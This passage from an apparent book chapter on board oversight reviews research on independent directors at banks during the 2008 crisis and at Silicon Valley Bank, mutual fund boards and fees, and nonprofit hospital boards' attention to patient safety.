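Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal would change who appoints independent directors and who can remove them, the two questions that research on boards covers best. It would do much less about a founder whose staff would leave with him. Before voting to remove such a founder, a director needs to arrange a credible successor and enough staff support to keep the company running without him.

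## Bank boards in the 2008 financial crisis

By January 2008 Citigroup had lost $18 billion on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. JPMorgan Chase, another large New York bank, had lost $1.3 billion. In Switzerland, UBS had lost $13.5 billion and Credit Suisse $1 billion. Interest rates and house prices can't explain such large gaps between banks in the same country, so researchers looked at how each bank was run, including who sat on its board.

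The crisis gave researchers a better test than ordinary years do, because they could record each board's makeup at the end of 2006 and then see how the bank coped with a shock that no single board had caused. Endogeneity remains a problem, since banks had chosen those boards for their own reasons, but the later losses can't have affected the makeup they recorded.

### Why shareholders may want a bank to take more risk

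Banks fund themselves mostly with borrowed money. At a typical large financial firm in 2006, debts and deposits came to 93% of assets, so a 7% fall in the value of the assets would have wiped out the shareholders. Further losses fall on creditors, or on the government if it insures the deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to check what the bank does with their money, and they don't demand higher interest when it takes more risk.

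Suppose a bank has $92 billion of insured deposits and can fill its books with safe loans or risky ones. The safe loans will be worth $101 billion in a year. The risky loans have a 90% chance of being worth $104 billion and a 10% chance of being worth $60 billion. Ignoring interest on the deposits, the expected results are:

| | Safe loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders receive | $9 billion | $10.8 billion |
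| Deposit insurer pays | Nothing | $3.2 billion |
| Net value to both together | $9 billion | $7.6 billion |

The risky loans destroy $1.4 billion of value but make the shareholders $1.8 billion richer, so a diligent independent director who understands the figures and puts shareholders first will vote for them. If the chief executive is more cautious than the shareholders, a more independent board makes the bank riskier.

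Some factors discourage risk-taking. Regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount of equity, and a bank that expects many profitable years has something to lose by failing. Directors may also feel responsible to depositors and regulators. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether independent directors make a bank safer.

### Independent boards and larger losses for shareholders

*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012), the best-known study of the question, compared 296 banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion of assets. It counted any director who was not a full-time employee as independent, which is looser than the stock exchanges' test and would include the bank's own lawyer. On average, 82% of directors were independent by this definition.

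Between January 2007 and September 2008, just before the largest government rescues, the average firm's shares lost 29% of their value. Among firms in the same country, after adjusting for size, debt and industry, a board with a ten-point higher share of independent directors was associated with a return about four points lower. A firm with nine independent directors on a board of ten would therefore be expected to return about eight points less than a similar firm with seven.

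Firms with more independent boards also wrote down more of their assets. This could mean that they had bought worse assets, or that their directors made managers admit the losses sooner.

Erkens and colleagues first checked whether independent directors had encouraged risk-taking before the crisis. They measured risk by each firm's chance of defaulting within a year, as estimated in December 2006, and by the volatility of its shares over the previous three years. They found no detectable link between either measure and board independence. Both measures were higher at firms where institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension plans, owned more of the shares. So the pressure to take risks seems to have come more from shareholders than from directors.

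Fifty-seven of the firms sold new shares during the crisis, raising 2% of their assets on average. Firms whose boards were more independent raised more, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the write-downs. When they excluded those 57 firms, the four-point penalty shrank to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

### How new capital moves money from shareholders to creditors

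Selling new shares harms a bank's existing shareholders when the bank might fail, even though the bank receives cash in return. Suppose a bank owes $92 billion, and its assets will turn out to be worth either $100 billion or $88 billion, with equal probability. The shareholders get $8 billion in the good case and nothing in the bad one, so their shares are worth $4 billion. The creditors get $92 billion or $88 billion, so their claims are worth $90 billion.

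Now the bank raises $4 billion from new investors and keeps it in cash. Its assets will be worth $104 billion or $92 billion, so the creditors get their full $92 billion either way. All the shares together are worth $6 billion, half of the $12 billion left over in the good case. The new investors won't put in $4 billion unless they get shares worth $4 billion, so the old shareholders are left with $2 billion, half of what they had before. The creditors gain the $2 billion that the old shareholders lose, or the insurer does if the creditors are insured depositors.

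Markets reacted roughly as the example implies. In the three days around the announcement of a share sale, the firm's shares fell by 2.3% relative to the world market. The cost of insuring its debt against default also fell, by about 0.04 percentage points a year relative to other firms. If investors had seen the sale only as a sign of more losses to come, the debt should have looked riskier.

The explanation fits the direction of the gap but probably not its size. Only about one firm in five sold shares, and a 2.3% price drop at those firms is too small to produce a gap of four points for every ten points of independence. Prices may have fallen earlier, when investors began to expect the sale. Or the firms that needed money may have been in the deepest trouble, in which case leaving them out also removes many of the worst results. The estimate for the remaining 239 firms is also imprecise,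 and is compatible with either no effect of independence or the original four points.

### Whether this was bad oversight

The independent directors did badly if a board's purpose is to protect shareholders, but they did something useful if it is to keep other people from bearing the bank's losses. Erkens and colleagues matched each firm that raised capital with one that had done about as badly until then but had not raised any. Only 2% of the firms that raised capital disappeared from the stock exchange during the crisis, compared with 11% of the others, though some of the firms that disappeared may have been bought rather than failed. By the end of 2009, the two groups' shares had performed about equally badly, though government rescues may have hidden some of the benefit of raising capital privately.

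The directors may have been trying to avoid regulatory intervention or protect their reputations from a bankruptcy, rather than thinking of creditors. A bank that admits its losses has to restore its capital or face intervention by regulators. Whatever their motives, boards with more outsiders were more willing to impose a visible cost on the shareholders who had elected them.

They did so late, however. If independent directors had been better at judging risk, their banks should have looked safer in 2006, before they needed the capital, but in this sample they didn't. The study supports the idea that independent directors respond to a danger once it is obvious, but not the stronger claim that they foresee it.

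### Shareholder-friendly boards and financial experts

In *The credit crisis around the globe* (2010), Beltratti and Stulz studied 98 large banks from several countries, using a commercial rating of how shareholder-friendly each board was. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz think these boards had pushed before the crisis for risks that everyone expected to pay off. They also found that a bank's capital, reliance on deposits and profitability mattered more than its governance.

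That reading assumes that executives misjudged the danger in good faith, and research partly supports this. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that bank chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and lost huge sums. If so, independent directors could have helped only by knowing something the executives didn't. But Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann found that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had cashed out large amounts before those firms collapsed, so they had less to lose than the final share price suggests.

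Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, studied board independence and financial expertise separately at American banks with at least $1 billion of assets. Their sample covers 193 to 322 banks a year from 2003 to 2008 and uses the exchanges' definition of independence. Before the crisis, banks with more independent boards had steadier share prices, which is some evidence that independent directors restrained risk-taking. During the crisis, independence had no consistent link with returns.

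By contrast, only a minority of independent directors had financial expertise. Minton and colleagues counted an independent director as a financial expert if he or she had ever worked in a financial firm, in a finance job elsewhere, as a professor of a subject such as accounting, or as a professional investor. Experts made up only 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. More than a fifth of the banks had none, and JPMorgan Chase had two among twelve.

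Banks with more experts on their boards had more volatile shares before the crisis, and the larger ones also had less equity to absorb losses. Shares of banks with more experts did better in 2006 and worse in 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher in expertise lost about five percentage points more, on top of an average loss of 40%. After the researchers also controlled for each bank's real estate lending and funding, this difference disappeared for the full sample but remained for the larger banks.

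The experts may have voted for more risk because they understood that the government would bear part of any loss, as in the invented bank. Or banks that wanted to take more risk may have recruited directors from finance. Minton and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations and warn against reading their results as causal.

This seems to contradict the link that Fernandes and Fich found between directors' experience and fewer bank failures, but the two studies measured different things. Fernandes and Fich counted years of experience in banking, while only 12% of the experts in the other sample were commercial bankers. Similarly, among 72 listed European banks, the better performers had more banking experts on their supervisory boards, while the banks with more independent boards had worse returns.

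In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010) found that American banks with more directors who had been executives at a bank or insurance company had lower returns during the crisis. The evidence on expertise is therefore mixed even for directors who knew banking, not just finance. It gives no strong reason to think that adding experts to a board will reduce risk when shareholders benefit from taking it.

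### Committees and risk officers

All of these studies describe the composition of the whole board, but its structure (which directors do what and who reports to them) may matter more.

Yeh, Chung and Liu (2011), in *Committee Independence and Financial Institution Performance during the 2007–08 Credit Crunch*, found that among the largest financial institutions in the G8 countries, those with more independent directors on their audit and risk committees performed better in the crisis. The link was stronger in civil-law countries, where the law tends to protect investors less. It was also stronger at institutions that had taken excessive risks, which had done well in 2005 and 2006 and then did badly.

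This matches the evidence on misconduct, where independence on the audit committee also had the strongest association. It suggests that a few independent directors with a specific job can achieve more than a large independent majority without one. Yeh and colleagues measured how well the institutions performed, so their results don't show how creditors or taxpayers fared.

Aebi and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether it matters whom the chief risk officer reports to. This executive measures the bank's exposures and is supposed to warn when they grow too large. A risk officer who reports only to the chief executive has to send warnings through the person whose plans they threaten. Aebi and colleagues read the 2006 filings of 372 American banks and recorded, among other things, whether each bank had a risk committee and whether the risk officer sat on the executive board. For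 85 of the larger banks, they also recorded whom the risk officer reported to.

Between July 2007 and December 2008, shares in those 85 banks lost 26% on average. Returns were 24 to 39 percentage points higher at banks where the risk officer reported to the board, and 28 to 37 points lower at banks where the officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks that disclosed neither arrangement. The ranges reflect which other factors the researchers took into account. Profits followed the same pattern.

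These effects are implausibly large for a difference in reporting lines, and they rest on very few banks. Seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The regressions used as many as 26 explanatory variables on as few as 54 banks, so two or three banks could account for much of the difference. Banks that gave the risk officer direct access to directors may also have been more careful in other ways. The result is weak evidence on its own, but it is a good reason to test the idea on more banks.

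Putting the risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference. Having a risk committee didn't help by itself either, and in some estimates banks with one did significantly worse unless it met often. By those estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the apparent harm of having one, but the average committee met about four times. Unlike in the G8 study, the proportion of independent directors on the committee had no clear effect, though only about a quarter of the 85 banks had a risk committee.

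To measure the strength of a bank's risk staff more broadly, Ellul and Yerramilli built a risk management index for large American bank holding companies. It combines facts such as whether the bank has a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the risk committee is. Pay is a rough indicator of power, since a risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive is probably hard to ignore. Minton and colleagues note that banks with the highest scores at the start of the crisis fared better in it. In the published version, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli also linked higher scores to smaller losses on the worst trading days.

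This study is the more persuasive of the two on structure because its index covers many features of many banks, instead of one feature of thirteen banks. It has the same weakness as the rest of the literature, since a cautious bank will both pay its risk officer well and lend carefully, so the first may not cause the second.

Even if a strong risk officer makes a bank safer, shareholders may not want one in good years. Aebi and colleagues point out that a risk officer who holds a bank back during a boom will make its returns look poor next to its competitors', which the board will struggle to explain to investors. A bank is therefore most likely to weaken the role during a boom, shortly before it needs a strong risk officer.

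### Large banks after the crisis

In response to the crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, wrote in 2010 that boards should take account of depositors and other stakeholders as well as shareholders. It also recommended that non-executive directors meet the chief risk officer regularly without other managers present. The Federal Reserve's 2014 rules, also a response to the crisis, require the chief risk officer of a large American bank holding company to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive.

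Vallascas, Mollah and Keasey, in *Does the Impact of Board Independence on Large Bank Risks Change*, tested whether independent directors behaved differently after this. They followed 262 large banks in 45 countries from 2004 to 2014. Their main measure of risk was the Z-score, which shows how far a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its equity:

Z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

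A higher Z-score means a safer bank. A bank that earns 1% on its assets, has equity equal to 8% of its assets, and whose return varies by 1.5 points in a typical year has a Z-score of 6. Raising its equity to 11% would lift the score to 8.

After 2009, banks with more independent boards were safer, with more equity and steadier profits. Their shares were also less volatile and lost less on the worst trading days. But this was true only of banks that governments had rescued. At the other banks, which made up most of the sample, board independence made no difference to risk before or after the crisis.

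Banks with more independent boards at the end of 2006 were more likely to need a bailout, and they took more public money relative to their size. Minton and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where banks with more independent directors were more likely to receive money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the government's main rescue fund.

These boards may have overseen their banks badly, but they may also have been quicker to accept help, just as boards with more outsiders were quicker to sell shares. Minton and colleagues add that the bailout money was fairly cheap and that the government may have preferred to give it to banks with independent boards. Taking a bailout is therefore a poor measure of how reckless a bank had been.

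Vallascas and colleagues think directors of rescued banks changed their behavior because regulators and the press were watching them. Supervisors can reject or remove bank directors, a power over their careers that shareholders of ordinary companies rarely use. Another possibility is that governments made the rescued banks hold more capital. That alone wouldn't explain why rescued banks with more independent boards were safer than other rescued banks, unless those boards were also more willing to comply. In either case, independence reduced risk only where an outside authority demanded lower risk.

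The studies differ in what they count as a bad outcome, and most of them count only what shareholders lost:

| Study | Sample | Measure of risk or loss | Result | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erkens and colleagues | 296 financial firms, 30 countries | Share returns; default risk and volatility before the crisis | More independence: lower returns, more capital raised, no difference in earlier risk | Existing shareholders, to the benefit of creditors |
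| Beltratti and Stulz | 98 large banks, several countries | Share returns | Shareholder-friendly boards: lower returns | Shareholders |
| Minton and colleagues | 193 to 322 US banks a year | Volatility, equity, share returns, bailouts | More independence: steadier shares before the crisis, more bailouts. More expertise: more risk, worse crisis returns at large banks | Shareholders; taxpayers took on risk at rescued banks |
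| Yeh and colleagues | Largest financial institutions in the G8 | Financial performance | Independent audit and risk committees: better performance | Not measured |
| Aebi and colleagues | 372 US banks, 85 for reporting lines | Share returns and profits | Risk officer reports to board: smaller losses, but only seven banks | Shareholders |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Large US bank holding companies | Share returns, losses on worst days | Stronger risk staff: smaller losses | Shareholders |
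| Vallascas and colleagues | 262 large banks, 45 countries | Z-score, volatility, bailouts | More independence: safer after 2009, but only at rescued banks | Taxpayers, at rescued banks |

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though it had much of what reformers asked for after 2008. Every director except the chief executive came from outside the bank, and the board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022.

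Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, who had deposited far more than the bank could lend. It put much of the money into long-term bonds that later lost value. When it disclosed a loss on selling some of them, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. About 94% of the deposits were above the insurance limit, so these depositors, unlike insured ones, had a strong reason to monitor the bank, but they seem to have noticed the problem all at once.

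In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision. It concluded that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. The Fed had supervised the bank, so it had a reason to blame the bank's leaders, but the review also criticized the Fed's own supervisors for acting too slowly.

According to the review, the board did not get adequate information from management and did not hold management to account. Reports to the directors did not highlight the risk of a cash shortage until November 2022, although conditions had been worsening for months. When the bank's own model showed that it had exceeded its limit on interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk. Executives' bonuses depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure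 of risk. A board can change how bonuses are set without information from management.

The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while interest rates were rising fastest. A direct reporting line from the risk officer to the board doesn't help when the position is vacant. In May 2022, supervisors told the bank that its board's oversight and its risk management were inadequate. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review found that the board had often treated such findings as paperwork to complete.

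Shareholders lost almost everything, and the FDIC is still suing the bank's former leaders. The government guaranteed all deposits, including those above the insurance limit, and initially estimated that this would cost the insurance fund $20 billion. The FDIC recovered much of that through a special charge on other banks.

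## Independent directors of mutual funds

A mutual fund pools many people's savings and invests them in shares or bonds. A management company, usually called the adviser, sets up the fund and picks its first directors, who then hire the adviser to run it. The fund has no employees, and its investors are both its owners and its customers. Each year the adviser charges a percentage of the fund's assets, so a 1% fee on a $1 billion fund brings in $10 million even in a year when the investors lose money.

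American law relies on independent directors to manage this conflict. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the adviser's contract lapses after its first two years unless the board or the investors renew it each year. A majority of the independent directors must also vote for renewal. Fund directors do little advising, so their main job is monitoring. Thousands of boards do this job, and researchers can compare their results in the same units.

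Fund investors can also protect themselves in a way most shareholders can't, by selling their shares back to the fund at any time for their portion of its assets. But sales charges, taxes and inattention keep many of them in bad funds, according to *Directors' Ownership in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, 2006).

### Who counts as independent

Under the Act, a director's independence depends on her ties to the fund's adviser, and anyone who has such ties is an "interested person". The ordinary test, whether a director works for the company, doesn't help because a fund has no employees. As Ferris and Yan (2007) summarize the Act's test in *Do independent directors and chairmen matter?*, an independent director can't be an employee of the adviser or a member of an employee's immediate family, work for a registered broker-dealer or own 5% of one, or have ties to the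 fund's recent lawyers. She can't own a stake in the adviser, but she may own shares in the fund.

The Act requires at least 40% of a fund's directors to be independent. In 2001 the SEC raised this to a majority for funds that use certain common exemptions from the Act. Most boards were already well above both thresholds. Ferris and Yan found that the average fund's board was 76% independent in 2002.

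The test doesn't cover who chose the director. The adviser appoints a new fund's board and often picks directors who already serve its other funds, as *Board Overlaps in Mutual Fund Families* describes. In Chen and colleagues' data, independent directors earned an average of $7,027 a year from one fund but $79,857 from all the funds they oversaw for the same adviser. The adviser can't legally remove a director, but it can press her to resign or not to stand again, so a quarrel over one fund could cost her the income from all of them.

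Kuhnen (2009), in *Business Networks, Corporate Governance, and Contracting in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that directors and advisers prefer to hire each other when they have dealt with each other more. She found no evidence that these ties made investors better or worse off, and thinks the benefits of better-informed monitoring and the harms of favoritism roughly cancel out. Close ties among directors seem to do harm in closed-end funds, whose investors sell their shares to other investors and not back to the fund. *The Effects of Internal Board Networks* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) links these ties to higher expenses and lower fund values.

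### Fees

Early studies suggested that independent boards negotiate lower fees. *Board structure and fee-setting in the US mutual fund industry* (Tufano and Sevick, 1997) found lower fees at funds with smaller boards and a larger share of independent directors. *Governance and boards of directors in closed-end investment companies* (Del Guercio, Dann and Partch, 2003) found the same pattern in closed-end funds.

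Both findings are weaker than they look. Funds run by the same adviser usually share a board, so a hundred funds with one board are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Ferris and Yan point out that when the earlier researchers counted each fund family once, the link between independence and fees was no longer statistically significant. Endogeneity is also a problem, since an adviser that plans to charge high fees may also choose a weak board.

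Later studies disagree about whether funds with more independent boards charge lower fees. Ferris and Yan studied 448 fund families in 2002 and found no evidence that fees were lower where boards were more independent or had an independent chair. Chen and colleagues found that funds with more independent boards charged higher fees overall, but lower fees among funds outside the 25 largest families. They note that regulators and the media were pushing large families in particular to add independent directors at the time, and suspect that this explains why their overall result differs from Tufano and Sevick's.

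Fund fees are measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. These are the estimates for a fund with $1 billion of assets:

| Difference between boards | Change in fees | Per year, for the fund | Per year, on $10,000 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% independent instead of 50%, all families (Chen and colleagues) | Up 7 basis points | $700,000 more | $7 more |
| 75% independent instead of 50%, smaller families (Chen and colleagues) | Down 11 basis points | $1.1 million less | $11 less |
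| Five more directors (Ferris and Yan) | Up 9 to 11 basis points | $900,000 to $1.1 million more | $9 to $11 more |

The median fund in Ferris and Yan's data charged 1.02% a year, or $102 on $10,000. Even the most favorable estimate for independence equals about a tenth of that fee, and is about as large as the estimate for having a smaller board.

### Replacing the adviser and merging funds

A board's strongest threat in a fee negotiation is to hire another adviser, but boards almost never do. Tufano and Sevick knew of only three cases in which a fund had ended its contract with the company that created it. One good reason is that investors who bought a fund because a particular company ran it may not want the directors to replace that company. But an adviser that knows it won't be replaced has little incentive to accept a lower fee.

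Merging a poorly performing fund into a better one is a less drastic remedy. The adviser may resist because it can lose fees, and the directors can lose their seats. Khorana, Tufano and Wedge found that independent boards tolerated less underperformance before agreeing to a merger. But according to Ferris and Yan's summary, the effect appeared only when every director was independent. An independent chair made no significant difference.

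This differs from the pattern in ordinary companies, where an extra independent director seems to help most on boards that have few. Perhaps one representative of the adviser on the board is enough to stop directors from discussing whether to close one of the adviser's funds. Or perhaps the few advisers who allow fully independent boards are also more willing to merge their bad funds.

### The trading scandal of 2003

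A mutual fund calculates its price once a day, normally at 4 p.m. in New York. In September 2003 regulators revealed that some advisers had allowed late trading, in which favored clients bought at that day's price after the deadline, having seen later news. Other clients used market timing, making rapid trades to exploit out-of-date prices.

Suppose a fund has $1 billion in shares, and news after 4 p.m. means they will rise 2% the next day. A favored client puts in $50 million at the old price and takes out about $50.95 million a day later. The client's money was never invested in the shares that rose, so the gain of about $950,000 comes from the other investors. In return for being allowed to trade this way, some clients put money in the adviser's other funds, which earned the adviser fees. By 2005 the industry had paid more than $3.1 billion in fines and restitution.

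Schwartz, in *Mutual Fund Conflicts of Interest*, blamed a "vastly deficient governance structure" that let management companies put their own interests first. Ferris and Yan tested whether fund families with less independent boards were more likely to be involved in the scandal, as would be expected if a lack of independence were to blame. In the 28 families in their sample that regulators had charged, an average of 77% of directors were independent, compared with 70% in the whole sample. After adjusting for the size of the family and other features of the board, they found no significant link between the scandal and either the share of independent directors or an independent chair.

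Twenty-eight cases are too few to rule out a benefit, though. In the main estimate, the odds of being charged were about 70% lower for fund families with an independent chair, but the estimate is so imprecise that the difference could be chance.

Fund families whose directors oversaw more funds, or earned more than the size of the job would predict, were more likely to face charges. Families without a committee on pricing, the process that the traders had exploited, had more than five times the odds of being charged, though the result was not significant in a smaller sample matched by size. As with audit committees, giving a few directors a specific job may matter more than adding independent directors to the board. But advisers that already care about fair pricing may be more likely to set up a pricing committee.

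### Directors who own shares in their funds

Fund directors don't have to invest in the funds they oversee. Since 2002 funds have had to publish, in broad ranges, how much each director holds. Chen and colleagues collected these reports for 2,435 funds. About 18% of the directors held nothing in any fund they oversaw. The median director had about $90,000 in total across those funds, and directors held shares in only a quarter of the funds they oversaw.

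Cremers, Driessen and colleagues (2008), in *Does Skin in the Game Matter?*, found that investors did worse when directors held little in the funds. They studied 134 share funds run by 19 large families from January 2002 to June 2004. The quarter of funds in families where independent directors held least earned 2.54% a year less than their risk and style would predict. The shortfall was 2.48% for funds in which the non-independent directors held least. Higher fees explained only a small part of the shortfall. Among the other three quarters, larger holdings made no clear difference, so the finding mainly concerns directors who own almost nothing in the funds.

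Directors may avoid funds they expect to do badly. To test this, Cremers and colleagues compared the funds each director had bought with the funds she oversaw but hadn't bought. The funds directors had bought did no better, which suggests that they weren't using inside knowledge to pick among funds. But a director who thinks the whole management company is poor may avoid all its funds, and the test would miss her because it covers only directors who bought some funds and not others.

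The incentive explanation is also hard to accept because the sums are small. If a director has $100,000 in her funds and lets fees rise by 11 basis points, she loses $110 a year, while the job pays about $80,000. Even a 2.5% shortfall in returns would cost her only $2,500. Low ownership may instead be a sign of an indifferent board or a poor adviser. The data cover only thirty months and 19 fund families, so a few bad families could account for much of the result. Chen and colleagues studied far more funds and found only a weak overall link between directors' holdings and later returns.

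Even if ownership makes fund directors more careful, this wouldn't show that equity helps when a company endangers outsiders. Fund directors are supposed to protect the fund's investors, and a director who owns fund shares suffers the same losses as they do. In the earlier launch example, the director's shares rose if the product succeeded, while nearly all the harm from a disaster fell on strangers. She would share their risk only if she lived near the plant or took the drug.

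Under the Act, a director who owns shares in the fund can still count as independent, but one who owns shares in the adviser cannot, because those shares would pay her when the fund's investors are overcharged. If a company's product may harm outsiders, the company's own shares are more like shares in the adviser than shares in the fund.

### The fight over the 75% rule

After the scandal, the SEC voted three to two in 2004 to require funds using the common exemptions to have an independent chair and a board that is at least 75% independent. Most funds already met or nearly met the 75% requirement, but only 19% had an independent chair in 2002, so the chair requirement would have changed far more boards. The chair controls the agenda and can decide how long the directors spend on fees.

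The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued to block the rule. In June 2005 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the SEC had the authority to set such conditions but had not properly considered their costs, or the alternative of only requiring funds to tell investors whether the chair was independent. The SEC adopted the same rule again eight days later. In April 2006 the court struck down both requirements because the SEC had relied on cost figures without giving the public a chance to comment on them.

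The court did not decide whether the requirements would work, and researchers disagreed. Besides the early fee studies, supporters could cite Ding and Wermers, who found that funds with more independent directors performed better and were more likely to replace underperforming portfolio managers. Opponents could cite Meschke's study of 169 fund boards, which found no evidence that more independent boards had lower fees or better returns. In Cremers and colleagues' sample, the gap in returns between the most and least independent boards could also easily have been due to chance. But this research was mostly about the share of independent directors, and because so many boards already had a large majority of them, it provided little evidence about the effect of moving from a small majority to a large one.

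The SEC never reinstated the two requirements. The 40% minimum and the 2001 majority condition remain, and many funds go well beyond them by choice.

Four years later, the Supreme Court gave independent directors' decisions on fees more legal weight. Investors in funds advised by Harris Associates had sued the firm over its fees, which were higher than those it charged institutional clients such as pension funds. In *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010), the Court ruled that an adviser breaks the law only if its fee is so far out of proportion to its services that honest bargaining could not have produced it. Courts may compare the fee with what other clients pay. But if well-informed independent directors approved it after a careful process, courts should give their decision considerable weight, even if the judges would have set a lower fee.

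This approach makes sense if the directors really bargain. If they don't, their approval mostly protects the adviser from lawsuits.

### How much directors achieve when the task is easy

A mutual fund's fee is among the easiest things for a board to oversee. The fee is published, the board reviews it every year, and a director can compare it with the fees of similar funds in an afternoon. She doesn't need to trust the adviser's account of a technical problem or estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

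Boards nevertheless allow very large differences in fees for nearly identical products. Ferris and Yan cite a study of 52 funds that tracked the S&P 500 index and so held nearly the same shares. Their annual expenses ranged from 6 to 135 basis points, or $6 to $135 per $10,000 invested. Some of the expensive funds may have offered better service or advice from a broker, but that seems unlikely to justify charging more than twenty times as much. The cheaper funds' fees were public, so directors of the expensive funds could easily have compared them with their own.

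## Nonprofit and hospital boards and patient safety

Most general hospitals in the United States are nonprofits, which have no owners, and most of their directors are unpaid volunteers. If the directors oversee a hospital badly, patients can die of infections, wrong doses or neglect. These boards are the closest large-scale parallel to overseers at AI companies who hold no equity and are supposed to prevent physical harm. Researchers can compare what hundreds of these boards do with how well their hospitals treat patients.

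Hospital deaths usually happen one at a time, often among patients who were already very ill. A hospital board should therefore have an easier job than a board trying to prevent a single rare disaster, because it gets many more chances to notice a danger it has overlooked.

### Why nonprofits have no owners

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, gave the best-known explanation of why nonprofits exist. A nonprofit can earn a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it can't distribute the surplus to the people who control it. Hansmann called this rule the nondistribution constraint. It also applied to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. The owners of an ordinary business have the right to control it and keep its profits, but in a nonprofit the directors have control and nobody has a right to the profits.

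Hansmann thought the ban on distributing profits solved a problem of trust. Suppose a donor gives a charity $100 to feed a family abroad. She can't see whether the family receives $90 worth of food or $10 worth. An owner could keep the difference, so the donor prefers an organization whose managers aren't allowed to keep it. The same reasoning applies to any service whose buyer can't judge its quality, such as nursing home care for someone with dementia.

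Hansmann recognized that hospitals fit this theory less well, because doctors can judge a hospital on their patients' behalf. He suspected that many hospitals were nonprofits mainly because they had started as charities.

The ban on distributing profits removes one reason for nonprofit hospitals to skimp on care, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for bad care. Fama and Jensen expected donors on the board to do the monitoring, but modern hospitals get most of their money from insurers and governments.

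A nonprofit hospital still has to pay its bills. Trustee's *Governing for Quality in a 'No-Outcome, No-Income' World* (2010), a workbook for hospital board members, recalls the old motto "no margin, no mission" and says most trustees came to believe that their main obligation was to keep the hospital financially sound.

### What American hospital boards paid attention to

Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein of Harvard ran the best-known survey of these boards. They approached the chairs of 1,000 nonprofit acute-care hospitals, according to *When quality matters to boards hospitals do better* (2009), a summary from the Association of Health Care Journalists. They heard from 722, at least 72% of those eligible.

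The chairs ranked six issues, including quality of care, financial performance and business strategy (HealthLeaders). Fewer than half put quality in their top two, and few reported any dedicated training in it (AHRQ PSNet, *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, 2010). Only 44% said quality was among their top two criteria for judging the chief executive (O'Reilly 2009, in a doctors' newspaper).

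Boards of high-performing hospitals behaved very differently from boards of low-performing ones. Hospitals whose chairs gave quality a high priority tended to do better on national measures, which at the time included whether heart-attack patients received the recommended drugs.

None of the chairs of low-performing hospitals rated their hospital's quality below that of a typical American hospital, and more than half rated it better. Some may have given the researchers a higher rating than they believed, but many probably didn't know their hospitals were doing poorly. The government was already publishing quality scores, so a chair could have checked her hospital's position in a few minutes, just as directors of expensive index funds could have compared their funds' fees with those of other funds.

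Jha's explanation is that trustees don't see clinical quality as their job. In AJMC's *Quality discussions need to start in a hospital's board room*, he said that most are community leaders who join to help raise money, and that they "don't want to step on doctors' toes". A volunteer who runs a local business can confidently read a balance sheet but may feel it isn't her place to ask a surgeon about infections.

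The survey can't show that attentive boards cause better care. A hospital in financial trouble may give worse care and also have a board that spends its meetings on the budget. A well-run hospital may collect better data on quality, which gives its directors something to discuss.

### Boards, managers and clinical quality in two countries

Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, examined how hospital boards might affect patient care. They scored management at 103 hospitals in the United States and England from 1 to 5, with an average of 2.85, according to Healthcare Finance News. They also scored how well each board used clinical quality measures and held managers to them.

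Relias Media reports that hospitals whose boards scored above the median had an average management score of 2.98, compared with 2.70 for the rest. When the board score was one standard deviation higher, the management score was 0.297 standard deviations higher. A simple correlation of that size would explain about 9% of the variation in management scores, a modest link despite the word "strongly" in the study's title. Better-managed hospitals in turn did better on clinical quality.

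The pattern makes sense, since directors don't treat patients and can affect care only through managers. But these results are also correlations. Of the hospitals with above-median management scores, 33.3% were teaching hospitals, compared with 14.3% of the others. A teaching hospital may attract both better managers and more demanding directors.

Evidence from England gives another reason for caution. Jha and colleagues later surveyed the chairs of English hospitals, and 132 of 171 responded. Nearly a third said their board members had substantial experience in quality of care, compared with 19% of American chairs, and English boards spent more of their time on it. Yet the link between a board's attention to quality and its hospital's results was generally weaker in England, and English chairs also greatly overestimated their hospitals' quality.

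Expertise and time do not seem to be enough to keep a board well informed about its own hospitals. English boards had both, yet two of the worst failures of hospital oversight on record happened in England.

### Mid Staffordshire

The Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, a public body, ran Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands. Such trusts have no shareholders, and their non-executive directors, as directors who aren't managers are called in Britain, receive a modest fee. Between 2005 and 2009, some patients at Stafford lay in soiled sheets for long periods, went without help eating or couldn't reach their water. Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries and published his final report in 2013.

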